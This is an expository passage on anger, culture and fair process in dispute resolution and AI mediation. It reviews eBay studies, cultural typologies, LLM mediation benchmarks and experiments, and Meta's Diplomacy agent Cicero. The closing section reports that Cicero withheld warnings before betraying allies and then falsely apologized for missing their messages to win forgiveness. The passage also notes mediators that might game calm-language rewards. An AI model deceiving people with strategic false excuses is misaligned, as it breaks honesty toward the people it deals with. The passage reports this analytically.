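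Friedman, Anderson and colleagues looked more closely at anger in *The Positive and Negative Effects of Anger on Dispute Resolution* (2004). They started with 681 SquareTrade cases in which someone had asked for a mediator. They dropped 217 in which the parties only wanted to change a rating, for example because someone had hit the wrong key, along with cases that got no reply or had an unclear result. Of the remaining 355, 42% settled.

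Software counted the percentage of angry words, such as "hate" and "pissed," in each side's opening comments. Angry filers tended to get angry replies (a correlation of .49), and disputes with angry replies settled less often. Once the researchers accounted for the reply, the filer's own anger no longer predicted whether the dispute settled. This suggests that anger makes settlement less likely by provoking the other side. The link between anger and settlement was weak, however, at about −.1 for either party.

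The exception concerned respondents with bad reputations, whom the researchers expected to be vulnerable because another bad rating would hurt them more. Let *r* be the number of negative and neutral ratings that a respondent has for each positive one, which averaged 0.04. In the study's regression, if one more word in every hundred of the filer's comments is angry, the log-odds of settlement change by about

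−0.49 + 12.03 × (r − 0.04)

For a respondent with a spotless record (r = 0), the change is about −0.97, which would cut a 42% chance of settling to a little over 20%. The effect disappears at r = 0.08. At r = 0.14 it is positive but not statistically significant, so the data show at most that anger does no harm there. Friedman and colleagues admit that people with bad records may respond differently because they know they are partly to blame, rather than because they are vulnerable. Under either explanation, an agent has little reason to write angry messages.

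Disputes in which feedback was itself an issue were more likely to settle, and this factor had the strongest correlation with settlement (.22) of any the study measured. A rating is something to trade, and the other side gives up little by removing it, so these disputes can settle even if wounded honor makes people stubborn. "I will give her a full refund if she takes the bad feedback off," one user wrote.

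### Dignity, face and honor cultures

People may react differently to the same insult partly because of where they grew up. Leung and Cohen (2011), in *Within- and between-culture variation*, distinguish three cultural logics that differ in what a person's worth depends on. In a dignity culture, everyone has worth that other people can't take away, so an insult does little lasting harm. In an honor culture, people must claim their worth and defend it against attack. In a face culture, worth also depends on others, but retaliating lowers it further. The word "face" has a wider meaning here than in Goffman's theory, where people everywhere have a face to lose.

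According to Hale and colleagues, researchers usually place Western societies in the dignity group, the Middle East and South America in the honor group, and East Asia in the face group. The theory predicts that someone from a dignity culture might shrug off an offense, someone from an honor culture might respond with open anger, and someone from a face culture might stop showing emotion. Software that looks for trouble by measuring anger may therefore miss a silent party who is as offended as one who is shouting.

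*Dignity, face, and honor cultures* (Aslani et al., 2016) compared negotiators in the United States, China and Qatar, which represented dignity, face and honor cultures respectively. Participants negotiated a new business relationship face to face with someone from their own country. The Chinese and Qatari negotiators relied more on competitive strategies than the Americans did. Such strategies can reduce joint gains, because negotiators who share less information understand each other's goals less well and miss trades. But the participants were making a deal rather than resolving a dispute, and with only one country for each type of culture, the study can't separate the effect of honor from other differences between Qatar and the United States.

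KODIS offers a broader test, because its players answered 18 questions about dignity, face and honor before the dispute. They rated statements such as "People must always be ready to defend their honor" on a seven-point scale. Hale and colleagues then used an algorithm to group countries with similar answers. It produced five groups:

- Poland, Greece, Mexico and Turkey
- the Netherlands, Germany, the United Kingdom, the United States and Canada
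- Italy, France and Portugal
- Nigeria and South Africa
- Sweden

The second group looks like typical dignity cultures, but the other countries don't fit the theory as well. France and Sweden, which the theory would also count as dignity cultures, fall outside that group, and Poland is grouped with Turkey. Some of this is probably noise, since Sweden contributed only about a dozen people. No East Asian country had enough players to be included, so the grouping provides almost no evidence about face cultures.

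A second result, with more practical importance, is that GPT-4o's emotion ratings did not predict players' feelings about the outcome equally well across countries. Hale and colleagues trained a statistical model on disputes between Americans and tested it on other disputes, repeating the procedure 1,000 times with different random halves of the American data. The model explained about 24% of the variation in feelings for new American pairs, 21% for Canadian pairs, 19% for British pairs, 14% for Mexican pairs and 5% for South African pairs.

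An AI mediator that relied on this model to judge satisfaction would therefore be nearly useless for two South Africans. Hale and colleagues can't tell why. GPT-4o may misread South Africans' messages, or the same emotions may have different consequences in South Africa. The model did better when a South African faced someone from another country, explaining 16%, which is hard to explain if South Africans are simply harder to read. With only 84 South African pairs, the 5% figure is also imprecise. Whatever the reason, developers should test such tools separately on each group that will use them, since a good average could hide a failure like this.

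### Problems with the typology

People vary more than the three types suggest. Leung and Cohen treat behavior as a product of culture, person and situation together, and emphasize that individuals may embrace or reject their culture's ideals. Cohen's earlier work with Richard Nisbett described a culture of honor in the American South, inside a country that the typology treats as a dignity culture. An AI mediator may therefore need to treat a Texan and a Vermonter quite differently, even though both are American.

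In KODIS, people who scored higher on dignity also tended to score slightly higher on face (a correlation of .17), so the types aren't opposites. Honor scores varied more from person to person than dignity or face scores. Vignoles and coauthors, who studied Mediterranean societies "often labeled" honor cultures, treat honor as having several facets. Someone might care intensely about their family's good name and very little about an insult from a stranger.

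Another limit of the questionnaires is that they often ask people about their culture rather than themselves. KODIS players were told to answer with their own culture in mind. In the study *Is an Emphasis on Dignity, Honor and Face more an Attribute of Individuals or of Cultural Groups?*, university students in 24 nations also rated how much the people around them emphasized dignity, honor and face. A student may report that everyone around them defends their honor but privately find this ridiculous. An agent that treated this answer as the student's own preference would bargain for something the student doesn't want.

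### How AI mediators cope with culture

Two benchmarks from 2026 test language models as mediators between people from different cultures. One of them, *CC-MEDIATION* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), uses 1,661 short conversations in which OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played both speakers. In one conversation, Ryan from Cyprus and Mia from Singapore disagree about what makes a good neighbor. The mediator should notice when the disagreement becomes a cultural conflict and then say something that helps.

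The benchmark measures success on a six-stage scale of attitudes to cultural difference, which runs from denying that the difference exists to making several cultural viewpoints one's own. People at the second stage see the other culture as a threat, and by the fourth they accept it as equally valid. An AI judge places the listener on the scale after each message, and the score is the average number of stages gained over the rest of the conversation.

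Six models were tested on 158 conversations. In the timing task, the right moment to step in was always one of six turns, so random guessing would succeed about 17% of the time. The guidance in the last column described how to respond to a speaker at each stage.

| Model | Chose the right turn | Stages gained, no guidance | Stages gained, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35.8% | 1.25 | 1.45 |
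| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33.3% | 1.44 | 1.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.7% | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22.0% | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 15.7% | 1.28 | 1.48 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 11.3% | 0.69 | 0.74 |

Most of the models' mistakes came from stepping in too early. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so in 84% of conversations, and asking it to reason step by step raised the figure to 94%. Five of the six models stepped in at turns that contained fewer signs of conflict than the other turns. A mediator that lectures two people about cultural understanding before they have disagreed may well offend both.

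Training greatly improved the models' timing. After Lee and colleagues trained the three smallest models on other conversations from the benchmark, those models chose the right turn 92% to 98% of the time. This may be partly because the speakers in these conversations chatted about neutral topics until they were instructed to start a conflict. Real quarrels rarely have such a clear starting point.

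The scale rewards a mediator for changing what one person thinks of the other's culture, but many parties only want to settle and never asked for help improving their attitudes. A party can also score well by being polite, and Lee and colleagues warn that a message expressing acceptance may be an attempt to save face or avoid conflict. They also warn against using the scale to suppress legitimate disagreement by calling it ethnocentric.

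The other benchmark measures agreement, which is closer to a mediator's purpose. In *SoCRATES*, Yun, Park and colleagues (2026) turned real public disputes into 40 scenarios and had DeepSeek-V3.2 play the parties. They tested eight mediators: GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemma 4 26B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Solar Pro 3, Nemotron 3 120B and two sizes of Qwen3. Each mediator's score is the share of the remaining disagreement it removes, compared with the same dispute without a mediator. The best mediator averaged only about a third.

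Yun and colleagues varied culture by giving each party a Korean, American or Chinese identity and testing all six pairings. Scores fell as the parties' cultural profiles moved further from American norms. These changes were smaller than those caused by the parties' bargaining style or emotional reactivity, but they were the most systematic. The researchers conclude that the mediators handle American values better than East Asian ones.

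This conclusion may be right, but the test depends on stereotypes. The researchers made a party "Korean" by adding to its instructions a summary of South Korea's scores on six dimensions of national culture devised by the psychologist Geert Hofstede. Everyone also spoke English, so the test left out forms of address and other ways Korean speakers show respect. The benchmark therefore measures how well a mediator handles DeepSeek's portrayal of a person who matches a national average. The researchers used human judges to check that DeepSeek could play calm and excitable people, but relied on earlier work for cultural identity. Models stronger than any in the two benchmarks now exist and may cope better, but only tests with real people from these countries could show whether they do.

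### Guessing a user's culture or asking

An AI mediator that ignores culture will in practice follow the habits most common in its training data, which are probably American. It might urge an offended party to speak frankly in front of the person who insulted them, or it might treat silence as consent.

A system that infers people's values from their nationality can misjudge many of them. In an invented example, 60% of users from one country and 30% from another would prefer a public retraction to a larger refund. A system that assumes everyone from the first country wants the retraction and everyone from the second wants the refund will be wrong about 40% of the first group and 30% of the second. If it asks users instead, and one in five in each group gives a misleading answer, it will be wrong about only 20% of each. When people answer reasonably honestly, guessing from nationality is more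 accurate than asking only if preferences within a country are very uniform.

Guessing from nationality is also unfair to the people it gets wrong. A system could offer money to one buyer and soothing words to another with the same complaint, only because they hold different passports. A seller's agent that expected some nationalities to respond to insults with fury might give in to them sooner, or refuse to deal with them. Human institutions already show tact selectively, and in questionable ways. Goffman quotes a senior British civil servant who explained, cynically, that an official's feelings matter in proportion to rank. Software could easily learn a similar rule about customers.

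Asking the parties what matters to them avoids most of this. The points exercise in KODIS shows that this is practical, and it didn't require players to name their country. The 40 points a buyer gives to the removal of a review are better evidence of the buyer's concern for honor than nationality would be.

People dislike admitting that they fear humiliation, and in a face culture, asking "Are you worried about losing face?" might itself embarrass them. A mediator could instead ask each side about practical arrangements, privately and before the parties meet. It could ask whether they would rather talk directly or have the mediator carry messages, whether the first proposal should come from them, the other side or the mediator, and whether the final agreement should explain what happened or only list what each side will do. People can answer these questions without confessing to pride, and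 each answer changes what the mediator does next.

Knowledge of cultures still helps a mediator decide what to ask. If it knows how much a written apology can matter in some places, it might ask any user whether they want one. If someone goes quiet, wherever they come from, it can ask them privately whether something offended them. Lee and colleagues recommend similar restraint in their own benchmark, whose stages describe a single message and never the speaker.

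Until the parties have answered, the mediator needs defaults unlikely to offend anyone. It can address people formally, avoid commands and raise accusations only in private. These habits do little harm where people don't need them, but the mediator should drop them when someone asks it to. A user who asks for a public correction, for example, shouldn't get a discreet settlement on the assumption that everyone prefers one. The mediator doesn't have to grant every request, though, particularly if the user's code of honor calls for revenge.

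## Fair process and what AI mediators do with anger

People accept a disappointing result more readily when they think the process behind it was fair. A jersey buyer who gets only half the money back may resent it less if the seller first asked what went wrong. Psychologists call this fairness of process *procedural justice*, as distinct from the fairness of what each side gets. Procedural justice matters a great deal in AI mediation because the mediator has no refund or apology of its own to give.

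### What makes a process feel fair

In 1975, John Thibaut and Laurens Walker published studies in which people were more satisfied with a dispute procedure when they thought it was fair, regardless of how well they did. They distinguished control over the decision from control over the presentation of evidence and arguments. People wanted to keep much of the control over presenting their case even when someone else would decide it. *Just Negotiation* (Hollander-Blumoff, 2010) reviews the research that followed.

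Later researchers called this *voice*. Tom Tyler, Allan Lind and others found that people also look for respect, neutrality, and a decision maker they can trust. Voice seems to help even when it is unlikely to change the decision. That should worry designers, because a chatbot that collected complaints and ignored them might still leave people more satisfied.

Researchers disagree about why people care about fair process. Thibaut and Walker thought people valued it because it tends to produce a fair result. Lind and Tyler argued that fair treatment matters in itself, because people learn from it where they stand in their group. Kees van den Bos and Lind suggested that when people can't tell whether a result is good, they judge it by how they were treated.

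These theories make different predictions about AI mediators. If people want voice because it improves the result, software that conveys their arguments accurately should do nearly as well as a human mediator. If they want a sign of their standing, courtesy from software may mean little to them, since the software isn't a member of their community. And if they use how they are treated to judge whether a deal is good, polite software could reassure them about a deal they should refuse.

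Hollander-Blumoff argues that neutrality and trustworthiness still apply, in a different form, when two parties negotiate directly without a judge. The parties can rely on an outside standard, such as the market price, and each can ask whether the other is telling the truth and will keep promises.

In *Procedural justice in negotiation*, Hollander-Blumoff and Tyler (2008) tested this in two studies of simulated negotiations. When law students playing attorneys in a contract dispute felt the process had been fair, they found the talks more pleasant and collaborative and were more enthusiastic about recommending the settlement to their client. In the study where the parties had little to gain by trading across issues, feeling fairly treated was unrelated to how much money a student won. In the study with more to gain, fairer treatment was associated with a more even split of the extra value.

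Hollander-Blumoff takes this as a sign that fair treatment doesn't systematically "bamboozle" people into poor deals. But both studies are correlational. The researchers didn't assign anyone to be courteous, so students who were pleased with their deal may have remembered the talks more favorably. The students also had no real clients, so the researchers couldn't see whether anyone would have kept the agreement.

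Dean Pruitt and colleagues followed up on real mediations six months later. How fair people had found the process was a better predictor of whether they were keeping to the agreement than how happy they had been with its terms. A mediation service that wants refunds to arrive therefore has a practical reason to care about process.

### Acknowledging the other side's arguments

*Acknowledging the Other Side in Negotiation* (Ward, Disston and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment with 39 undergraduates who strongly favored legalizing marijuana. Each discussed the subject for five minutes with a supposed opponent, who secretly worked for the researchers and listened politely without giving way. The students then rated ten proposals for legalization, nine of which included a concession to opponents.

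The opponent next offered a proposal that the student had just rated "somewhat attractive," the middle of the scale. She told 19 of the students that she had come with a different proposal but had changed it in light of what they said. She told the other 20 that she had prepared this proposal beforehand. The students believed that a polling firm would use their views in its advice to the state legislature only if the pair settled on one proposal, so they had a reason to agree.

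Of the students who heard the acknowledgment, 63% accepted the proposal, compared with 40% of the others. Both groups had been able to speak, so having a say wasn't enough to persuade most people. The acknowledgment made students like their opponent more, which seemed to account for part of the effect, but it didn't improve their view of the proposal.

With so few students, the difference comes down to four or five people and could easily be due to chance. It is statistically convincing only after adjusting for the stronger views that the acknowledged group happened to start with. The comparison is also a little unfair because the other students learned that their arguments had changed nothing, and some may have been reacting to that rebuff. And the pairs were arguing about policy, so no one had been wronged. A cheated customer probably wants the seller to admit the wrong, not just acknowledge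 a good point.

The acknowledgment in this experiment was also a lie. The researchers had signaled to the opponent which proposal to offer, and nothing the student said had changed it. An AI negotiator could easily add the same flattering sentence to every offer. It could also acknowledge the other side's influence honestly, and more reliably than most people, by recording what it had planned to offer. If the seller raises the refund from $25 to $50 after reading about the nephew, the seller's agent can truthfully say so, but it should leave the sentence out if it had planned to offer $50 all along.

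### Reading emotion from text

A mediator has to notice anger before it can respond to it. To detect emotion in the jersey disputes, Rakshit and colleagues gave GPT-4o each message with the conversation up to that point. The model divided a total score of 1 among joy, anger, fear, surprise, compassion, sadness and a neutral category. Hale and Gratch used GPT-4.1 in the same way, and it scored a seller's message, "NO REFUND ALL SALES ARE FINAL PERIOD", 0.9 for anger and 0.1 for neutral.

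Reading the whole conversation seems to help a model detect anger. Rakshit and colleagues compared GPT-4o with T5, an older model trained on Twitter posts that judged each message in isolation. T5 classified "I have proof, and you're not willing to look at it" as joy, whereas GPT-4o classified it as anger. GPT-4o's anger scores also correlated more strongly with the frustration that players reported (.54, against .29 for T5).

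Frustration is worth detecting because 33% of disputes in the quarter with the most reported frustration ended in impasse, compared with 6% in the quarter with the least. Compassion may also be a useful signal, since sellers in disputes that settled tended to show more of it from the start, and buyers returned it.

To see how well the labels match human judgment, Hale and Gratch had 255 people rate the emotions in 50 of the sellers' messages.

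| Emotion | Correlation between AI labels and human ratings |
|---|---|
| Anger | .58 |
| Compassion | .44 |
| Neutral | .39 |
| Joy | .32 |
| Sadness | .10 |
| Fear | .03 |

A correlation of .58 means that the AI's anger labels account for about a third of the variation in people's ratings. The labels are good enough to compare large groups of disputes but unreliable for any single message. The fear labels were essentially unrelated to people's ratings. In one example from Rakshit and colleagues that suggests why, GPT-4o classified "What if the shirt has been damaged?" as fear, though many readers would take it for a practical question.

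Human raters can judge only what a message expresses. Someone can type politely while furious, or use capital letters out of habit. Rakshit and colleagues also warn that software might label certain groups as angry and treat them unfairly. They found little sign of this in their own data, but if such bias did occur, a mediator that steps in whenever it detects anger would interrupt those groups more often.

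### An AI mediator in live disputes

The first tests of AI mediation in the jersey dispute used recorded conversations. In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (Hale, Kim and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 read KODIS dialogues one exchange at a time, without seeing how they ended, and rated the need for a mediator from 1 to 10. Its ratings averaged 5.5 in disputes that ended in impasse and 3.2 in those that settled. When 106 people compared its interventions with those of untrained humans, 71 preferred the AI's. These people were onlookers, though, and the messages they preferred may not help the people in the dispute.

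Hale and Gratch therefore put an AI mediator into live disputes. They recruited 164 Americans to play the seller and had GPT-4o play every buyer, because many human buyers don't get angry enough to need a mediator. Sellers had either no mediator, an AI mediator, or a human mediator, who was another online participant without professional training. For the AI mediator, GPT-5-mini rated the need to intervene from 1 to 10 after each message, and the larger GPT-5 wrote a message whenever the score was above 7. Human mediators earned a bonus that grew with the value the two sides created, and nobody earned a bonus after a walkout.

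| Mediator | Disputes | Ended in impasse | Mediator messages per dispute | Opportunities used to suggest a trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47.3% | 7.1 | 38% |
| None | 59 | 54.2% | – | – |
| Untrained human | 50 | 58.0% | 6.2 | 7% |

The differences in impasse rates were not significant (p = .53), so the experiment doesn't show that AI mediation helps people settle. All three rates were far higher than in KODIS, where fewer than one dispute in five ended in impasse. The rates may have been higher because the AI buyer was harder to deal with than most people.

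The AI did affect the sellers' language. Hale and Gratch added up the scores for anger, fear and sadness in the seller's messages directly before and after each mediator message. With the AI mediator, the average fell from .24 to .18. With human mediators, it didn't fall significantly. A burst of anger often fades by itself, so the researchers also had GPT-5-mini mark the points in the unmediated disputes where it would have intervened. The average didn't fall significantly at those points either. Joy and compassion rose from .09 to .14 after the AI's messages, but the difference between the three conditions was not significant.

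The evidence for the drop in negative emotion is weaker than it looks, because the total includes fear and sadness, the two emotions on which the AI's labels and the human ratings barely agreed. When Hale and Gratch analyzed anger separately, the difference between the conditions narrowly missed significance (p = .07). The AI probably calmed the sellers' language somewhat, but a change of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1 is small.

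The human and AI mediators differed most clearly in what they suggested. A typical human message told the parties that both would have to make some compromises, while the AI specified what those compromises could be. Sellers did better with the AI than with a human mediator when their priorities differed more from the buyer's (p = .04). The two sides' combined points followed the same pattern, but the result fell just short of significance (p = .056). A real mediator can't see both sides' points and would probably find such compromises harder to spot.

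### Calmer words and unmet grievances

One of the AI's proposals gave the parties two options. The buyer could post a brief apology while the seller took down the review the same day and gave a 20% store credit, or the buyer could return the jersey for a full refund. The first option treats an apology as one more item to swap for store credit. Many people would find the proposal sensible, but that swap could offend someone who holds the apology sacred, as payments offended the absolutists in the peace-deal experiments. The first option also has the buyer apologize, although nobody had established that the buyer did anything wrong.

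A seller who writes more calmly after such a message may feel understood, or may just be answering a practical question, such as which of two shipping arrangements to choose, that gives little reason to express anger. Some people are also more polite when a third party is present. The emotion scores would fall in all of these cases, and Hale and Gratch don't report whether sellers felt that anyone had acknowledged their complaint. Asking each seller privately afterwards whether the buyer had understood the complaint, and whether the buyer still owed them anything, would help to distinguish these explanations.

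Until someone runs that test, training a mediator to reduce negative emotion would be risky. A system rewarded for calm messages could earn its reward by changing the subject whenever someone mentioned the listing. People may also accept a settlement and still be unhappy with it, so Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) measure satisfaction separately from acceptance in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*. Their simulations, based on 330 real civil disputes in China, produced a pattern they call "surface-level consensus."

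### Feeling heard by a machine

The sellers in Hale and Gratch's experiment learned only at the end which of the others were software. An honest mediation service would tell people at the start, and research on emotional support suggests that knowing this could change how they respond.

People often feel well understood by AI-written messages. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), a study of support for people facing verbal harassment, participants rated how heard they felt at an average of 5.43 after replies from language models, 4.15 after replies from human experts, and 4.39 after replies from human non-experts.

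Knowing the source can cancel this advantage. In a 2024 study by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but not when people believed the replies came from AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* summarizes the study and reports that the two did equally well when labeled accurately. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) describes another experiment, in which AI wrote every reply and the researchers labeled some of them as human. People found the replies labeled as human more empathetic, but less so the more they suspected that AI had edited them.

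This penalty does not appear in every study. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), participants preferred relationship advice written by AI even when it was labeled as AI-written. However, 31% of them failed a check on whether they remembered the task, so many may have paid little attention to the label.

People can also value being understood by something they don't think cares about them. Chatbot users in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026) felt understood when a chatbot remembered details or recognized feelings they hadn't mentioned, though they doubted it could care. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) explains the mixed findings by separating how people judge a reply from how they judge its source.

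This is moderately good news for AI mediators. People apparently can feel about as heard by an AI they know is an AI as by a human stranger, though Wenger and colleagues' title suggests that many would still choose the human. But in all these studies, people sought comfort or advice from a listener who had done them no harm. The jersey buyer wants understanding from the seller, and a mediator's sympathy can't replace that.

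An AI mediator could help the two sides understand each other. It could summarize the buyer's complaint, ask the buyer to correct the summary, and then ask the seller to explain in their own words what the buyer thinks went wrong, without having to agree. The buyer would then have some evidence of being heard by the seller, which is what matters, even if both know that the mediator is a machine.

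### Harder disputes

The jersey dispute may be an unusually easy test for an AI mediator. The SoCRATES benchmark by Yun and colleagues covers eight kinds of conflict, from purchases to disputes between nations, and keeps only scenarios in which the simulated parties failed to agree in all three attempts without a mediator. It measures how much of the gap between the unmediated level of agreement and full agreement a mediator closes, so raising agreement from 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 closes a third of the gap. The eight mediators closed 25.9% of the gap on average, ranging from 15.7% for the smaller Qwen3 model to 34.4% for GPT-5.4-mini. On average, mediators closed 41% of the gap in purchase disputes but only 17% in disputes within organizations. In purchase disputes, the smaller Qwen3 model left the parties further apart than they would have been without it.

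Solar Pro 3 and the small Qwen3 model responded fastest when agreement slipped, but their advice was poor and they had the two lowest overall scores. When both parties were emotionally reactive, every mediator did worse, and interventions helped most early, before positions hardened.

Yun and colleagues measure only how far the parties agree. They leave satisfaction, procedural fairness, restored trust and emotional repair to future work because these are harder to score reliably. A mediator could therefore earn a high score by talking a wronged party into giving up.

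### What working mediators think

Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 professional mediators for *MedAIting with the Mediators*, 16 in the United States and five in the United Arab Emirates, with an average of nearly 14 years' experience. Many judged success more by whether the parties could talk to each other again than by whether they signed anything. One said that people sometimes come to get things off their chest, agree to disagree, and go back to work with no written resolution.

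They also described looking for the reason behind a demand. One of them suggested that a person who asks a colleague to turn down the temperature may be upset because an uncle died of pneumonia three years ago. A system that traded thermostat settings for desk space might settle that dispute without finding out why the person was upset.

Most were open to some help from AI. Sixteen wanted an unobtrusive assistant during sessions, ten wanted live notes or suggested questions, and eight wanted help with agreements because drafting can take up to seven hours. A divorce mediator thought AI could tell parties their chances in court, which she felt unable to do herself. Another mediator thought AI could replace judges but not mediators, because mediation depends on trust and emotion. She had seen an AI suggest a settlement figure that anchored the negotiation and stalled it. In Sankary's lease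 case, a chatbot's figure helped, but he kept it secret from the parties.

One mediator wanted a "tone-meter" that would detect angry messages and rephrase them. In her example, a parent writes "screw you, you know you were supposed to pick up the kids," and the polite version is "we need to talk. I thought you were picking up our child." The rewrite removes the insult, but it also drops the parent's accusation that the other parent knew about the arrangement and ignored it. By saying "I thought," the parent now allows that they may have been mistaken. An AI mediator that offers such rewrites should keep the writer's claim intact and let the writer approve the wording.

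### When anger is justified

Critics of mediation worried about softened accusations long before AI mediators existed. In *The Mediation Alternative* (1991), the law professor Trina Grillo argued that compulsory mediation of child custody disputes could harm women. Mediators steered couples away from blame and the past and toward future arrangements, which could keep a woman whose husband had wronged her from saying what she needed to say. Grillo thought the damage was greater because many women had already learned that their anger was unacceptable.

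The anthropologist Laura Nader argued more broadly that when institutions treat agreement as a virtue and conflict as a failing, they pressure people with just complaints to drop them. She called this coercive harmony. It suits those who benefit from the existing arrangement, since they have nothing to complain about and can easily stay calm.

An AI mediator could make this worse. Hale and Gratch's instructions covered unreasonable demands as well as hostile language, but software can probably detect an insult more easily than an unfair demand made politely. Garcia Ayala and colleagues point out that a practiced abuser may seem calm and rational while a traumatized victim seems incoherent or hostile. Software that judged cooperation by tone would favor the abuser. This conclusion comes from a design exercise, and nobody tested such a system, but it follows easily from how emotion labels work.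 The researchers also warn that a company paid per agreement would have a reason to prefer quick settlements.

Observers may reward the same habit. In *Robots in the Middle* (Tan, Westermann and colleagues, 2024), law students, the researchers and GPT-4o wrote interventions in 50 invented disputes. Encouraging productive emotional expression was among the humans' top three techniques but not GPT-4o's. In one dispute, B refuses to delete a picture of A from social media and makes fun of A. The human told B to delete it because keeping it up without A's consent was illegal. GPT-4o suggested that B post a different picture that both would find funny, and the evaluator preferred GPT-4o's message. Evaluators in general marked humans down for indicating fault, which a mediator is supposed to avoid, but A might reasonably have wanted someone to say that B was in the wrong.

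Mediators can reply that good practice makes room for anger. Hale and Gratch cite a survey by Douglas and Coburn in which most mediators said they promote the free expression of emotion. They also quote Picard and Siltanen, who call emotion "the pathway to discovering the values that are threatened." But mediators may not do what they say they do, and Grillo was criticizing mediators who believed they were being fair.

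Anger can also hurt the person who expresses it. In the eBay disputes described earlier, angry complaints tended to bring angry replies, and disputes with angry replies settled less often. A mediator who helps someone state a complaint without insults may improve their chances of getting what they are owed. Hollander-Blumoff and Tyler also found that people who felt fairly treated did no worse financially, which is somewhat reassuring. But their participants were law students of roughly equal power, so the finding can't settle whether the same is true of weaker parties.

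Another reply is that mediators can act when an agreement looks unjust. One mediator told Garcia Ayala and colleagues that he had persuaded a husband who wanted to leave his wife on the street to accept a fairer settlement. This works only if the mediator notices the problem. Another mediator thought a session had gone well until the husband wrote to tell her that his wife was verbally abusive. She admitted that she wouldn't have noticed otherwise.

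An AI mediator may miss as much, but it can easily offer both parties a private conversation before and after every session. It can also treat anger as a reason to ask a question. If the buyer writes "You're a crook and you changed the listing," the mediator can object to the name-calling and still ask the seller whether the listing changed. If it only asks the buyer to stay respectful, it lets the seller avoid a question that deserves an answer.

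Signs of coercion are a reason for more caution, but ending the mediation isn't always the safe choice. A divorce mediator told Garcia Ayala and colleagues about clients who knowingly give up things they could win in court because a long case would keep them married to an abuser. Software that automatically ended every such mediation would take away their quickest way out of the marriage. The researchers suggest that AI instead show a human mediator any evidence of coercion it finds, so the mediator can discuss the risks with the client in private and the client can decide whether to continue.

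## AI agents in the game Diplomacy and in real diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy is a popular test for AI negotiators because only one player can win. This makes it different from mediation, where the parties usually want their quarrel to end.

In Diplomacy, seven players each run a European power, starting in 1901. The map has 34 supply centers, which determine how many armies and fleets a power can keep, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. Before each move, the players talk privately in pairs, then all submit their orders at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, and attacks rarely succeed without support, so players need allies. But no rule makes players keep their promises. A player who promises to help France into Belgium can attack France instead, and France finds out only when the orders are revealed. The game therefore produces plenty of grievances, and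 each victim has to decide whether to deal with the betrayer again.

### How Cicero decided what to say

In 2022, Meta entered an AI agent named Cicero in an online Diplomacy league. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that it played 40 games against 82 people, who had not been told they were facing an AI. Cicero averaged 25.8% of the available score, and its opponents averaged 12.4%.

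Cicero began each decision by predicting what the other players would do. A model trained on human games estimated how often people would choose each set of orders, given the board and the conversation so far. A planning algorithm then adjusted this estimate toward moves that would benefit the player. For each player *i*, it looked for the strategy π that maximized

U = u(π) − λ · D(π, τ)

Here u is the expected value of the player's position, given what everyone else is likely to do. The estimate of human behavior is τ, D measures how far π departs from it, and λ sets the penalty for departing. If the other players' strategies stay fixed, the solution gives each action *a* a probability proportional to

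τ(a) × e^(u(a)/λ)

Suppose that Cicero has just betrayed England, and that people in England's place attack the betrayer 60% of the time and otherwise make peace, although attacking is worth only 0.20 to England and peace is worth 0.25. With λ = 0.1, the formula predicts an attack 48% of the time. Lowering λ to 0.02, which assumes a player more strongly guided by self-interest, reduces this to 11%. The formula accounts for England's anger only through τ, which reflects how people tend to act on it.

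Bakhtin and colleagues give a real example in which Cicero, playing France, offers England a truce. If England accepts, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw its fleet, and it withdraws its own. If England replies "Sorry, I can't trust that you won't stab me," Cicero predicts about a 90% chance of an attack and sends its fleet against Edinburgh. England's distrust changes Cicero's orders by changing its forecast. Cicero's goal gives no weight to whether England feels betrayed, unless England is likely to act on that feeling.

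Cicero chose the orders most likely to lead to the best position, with a very small bonus for moves that a person might make after the same conversation. To write messages, it used a language model that the team had trained on nearly 13 million messages from human games, labeling each message with the orders it implied. During play, the planner gave the language model the orders that Cicero intended to give that turn. It also supplied orders for the recipient, choosing the ones that would help Cicero most among those the recipient might plausibly agree to. The language model turned this plan into ordinary English.

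Several filters then checked each draft. Some looked for nonsense or for contradictions with the plan. Another estimated how the message would change the other players' moves and blocked it if those changes would hurt Cicero. This filter could stop Cicero from warning a player it was about to attack. Cicero also recalculated its plan every time it sent or received a message, so a sincere promise could be out of date minutes later.

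The paper acknowledges that Cicero considered conversation only in terms of the current turn's actions. It did not model how its words might affect a relationship over the rest of the game. So although an apology could help Cicero in later turns, Cicero did not choose its words for that purpose.

### Whether Cicero deceived people

Andrew Goff, a three-time Diplomacy world champion who worked on Cicero, thought honesty made it stronger. He told Vice, in *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*, that it learned not to volunteer information but usually answered honestly when someone asked about its plans. According to Screenshot Media's *Meta's new AI can deceive and beat humans*, he also praised it for never being "motivated by revenge," unlike many human players. *Human-level full-press Diplomacy (some bare facts)* quotes him admiring its ability to show empathy and build rapport while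 tying both to its strategic objectives.

Markus Zijlstra, another expert player who helped develop Cicero, describes a less flattering habit in Dharna, Lu and colleagues' *AI Finds A Way* (2026). When Cicero was about to do something that an ally would resent, every honest message it drafted would hurt its position, so the filter blocked them all and Cicero went silent. On the next turn it would often apologize for not having seen the ally's message in time. Zijlstra thinks it picked up this excuse from human players, who often use it after going silent. The false apology frequently won the ally's forgiveness and repaired the alliance, provided that Cicero hadn't used the excuse on that ally before.

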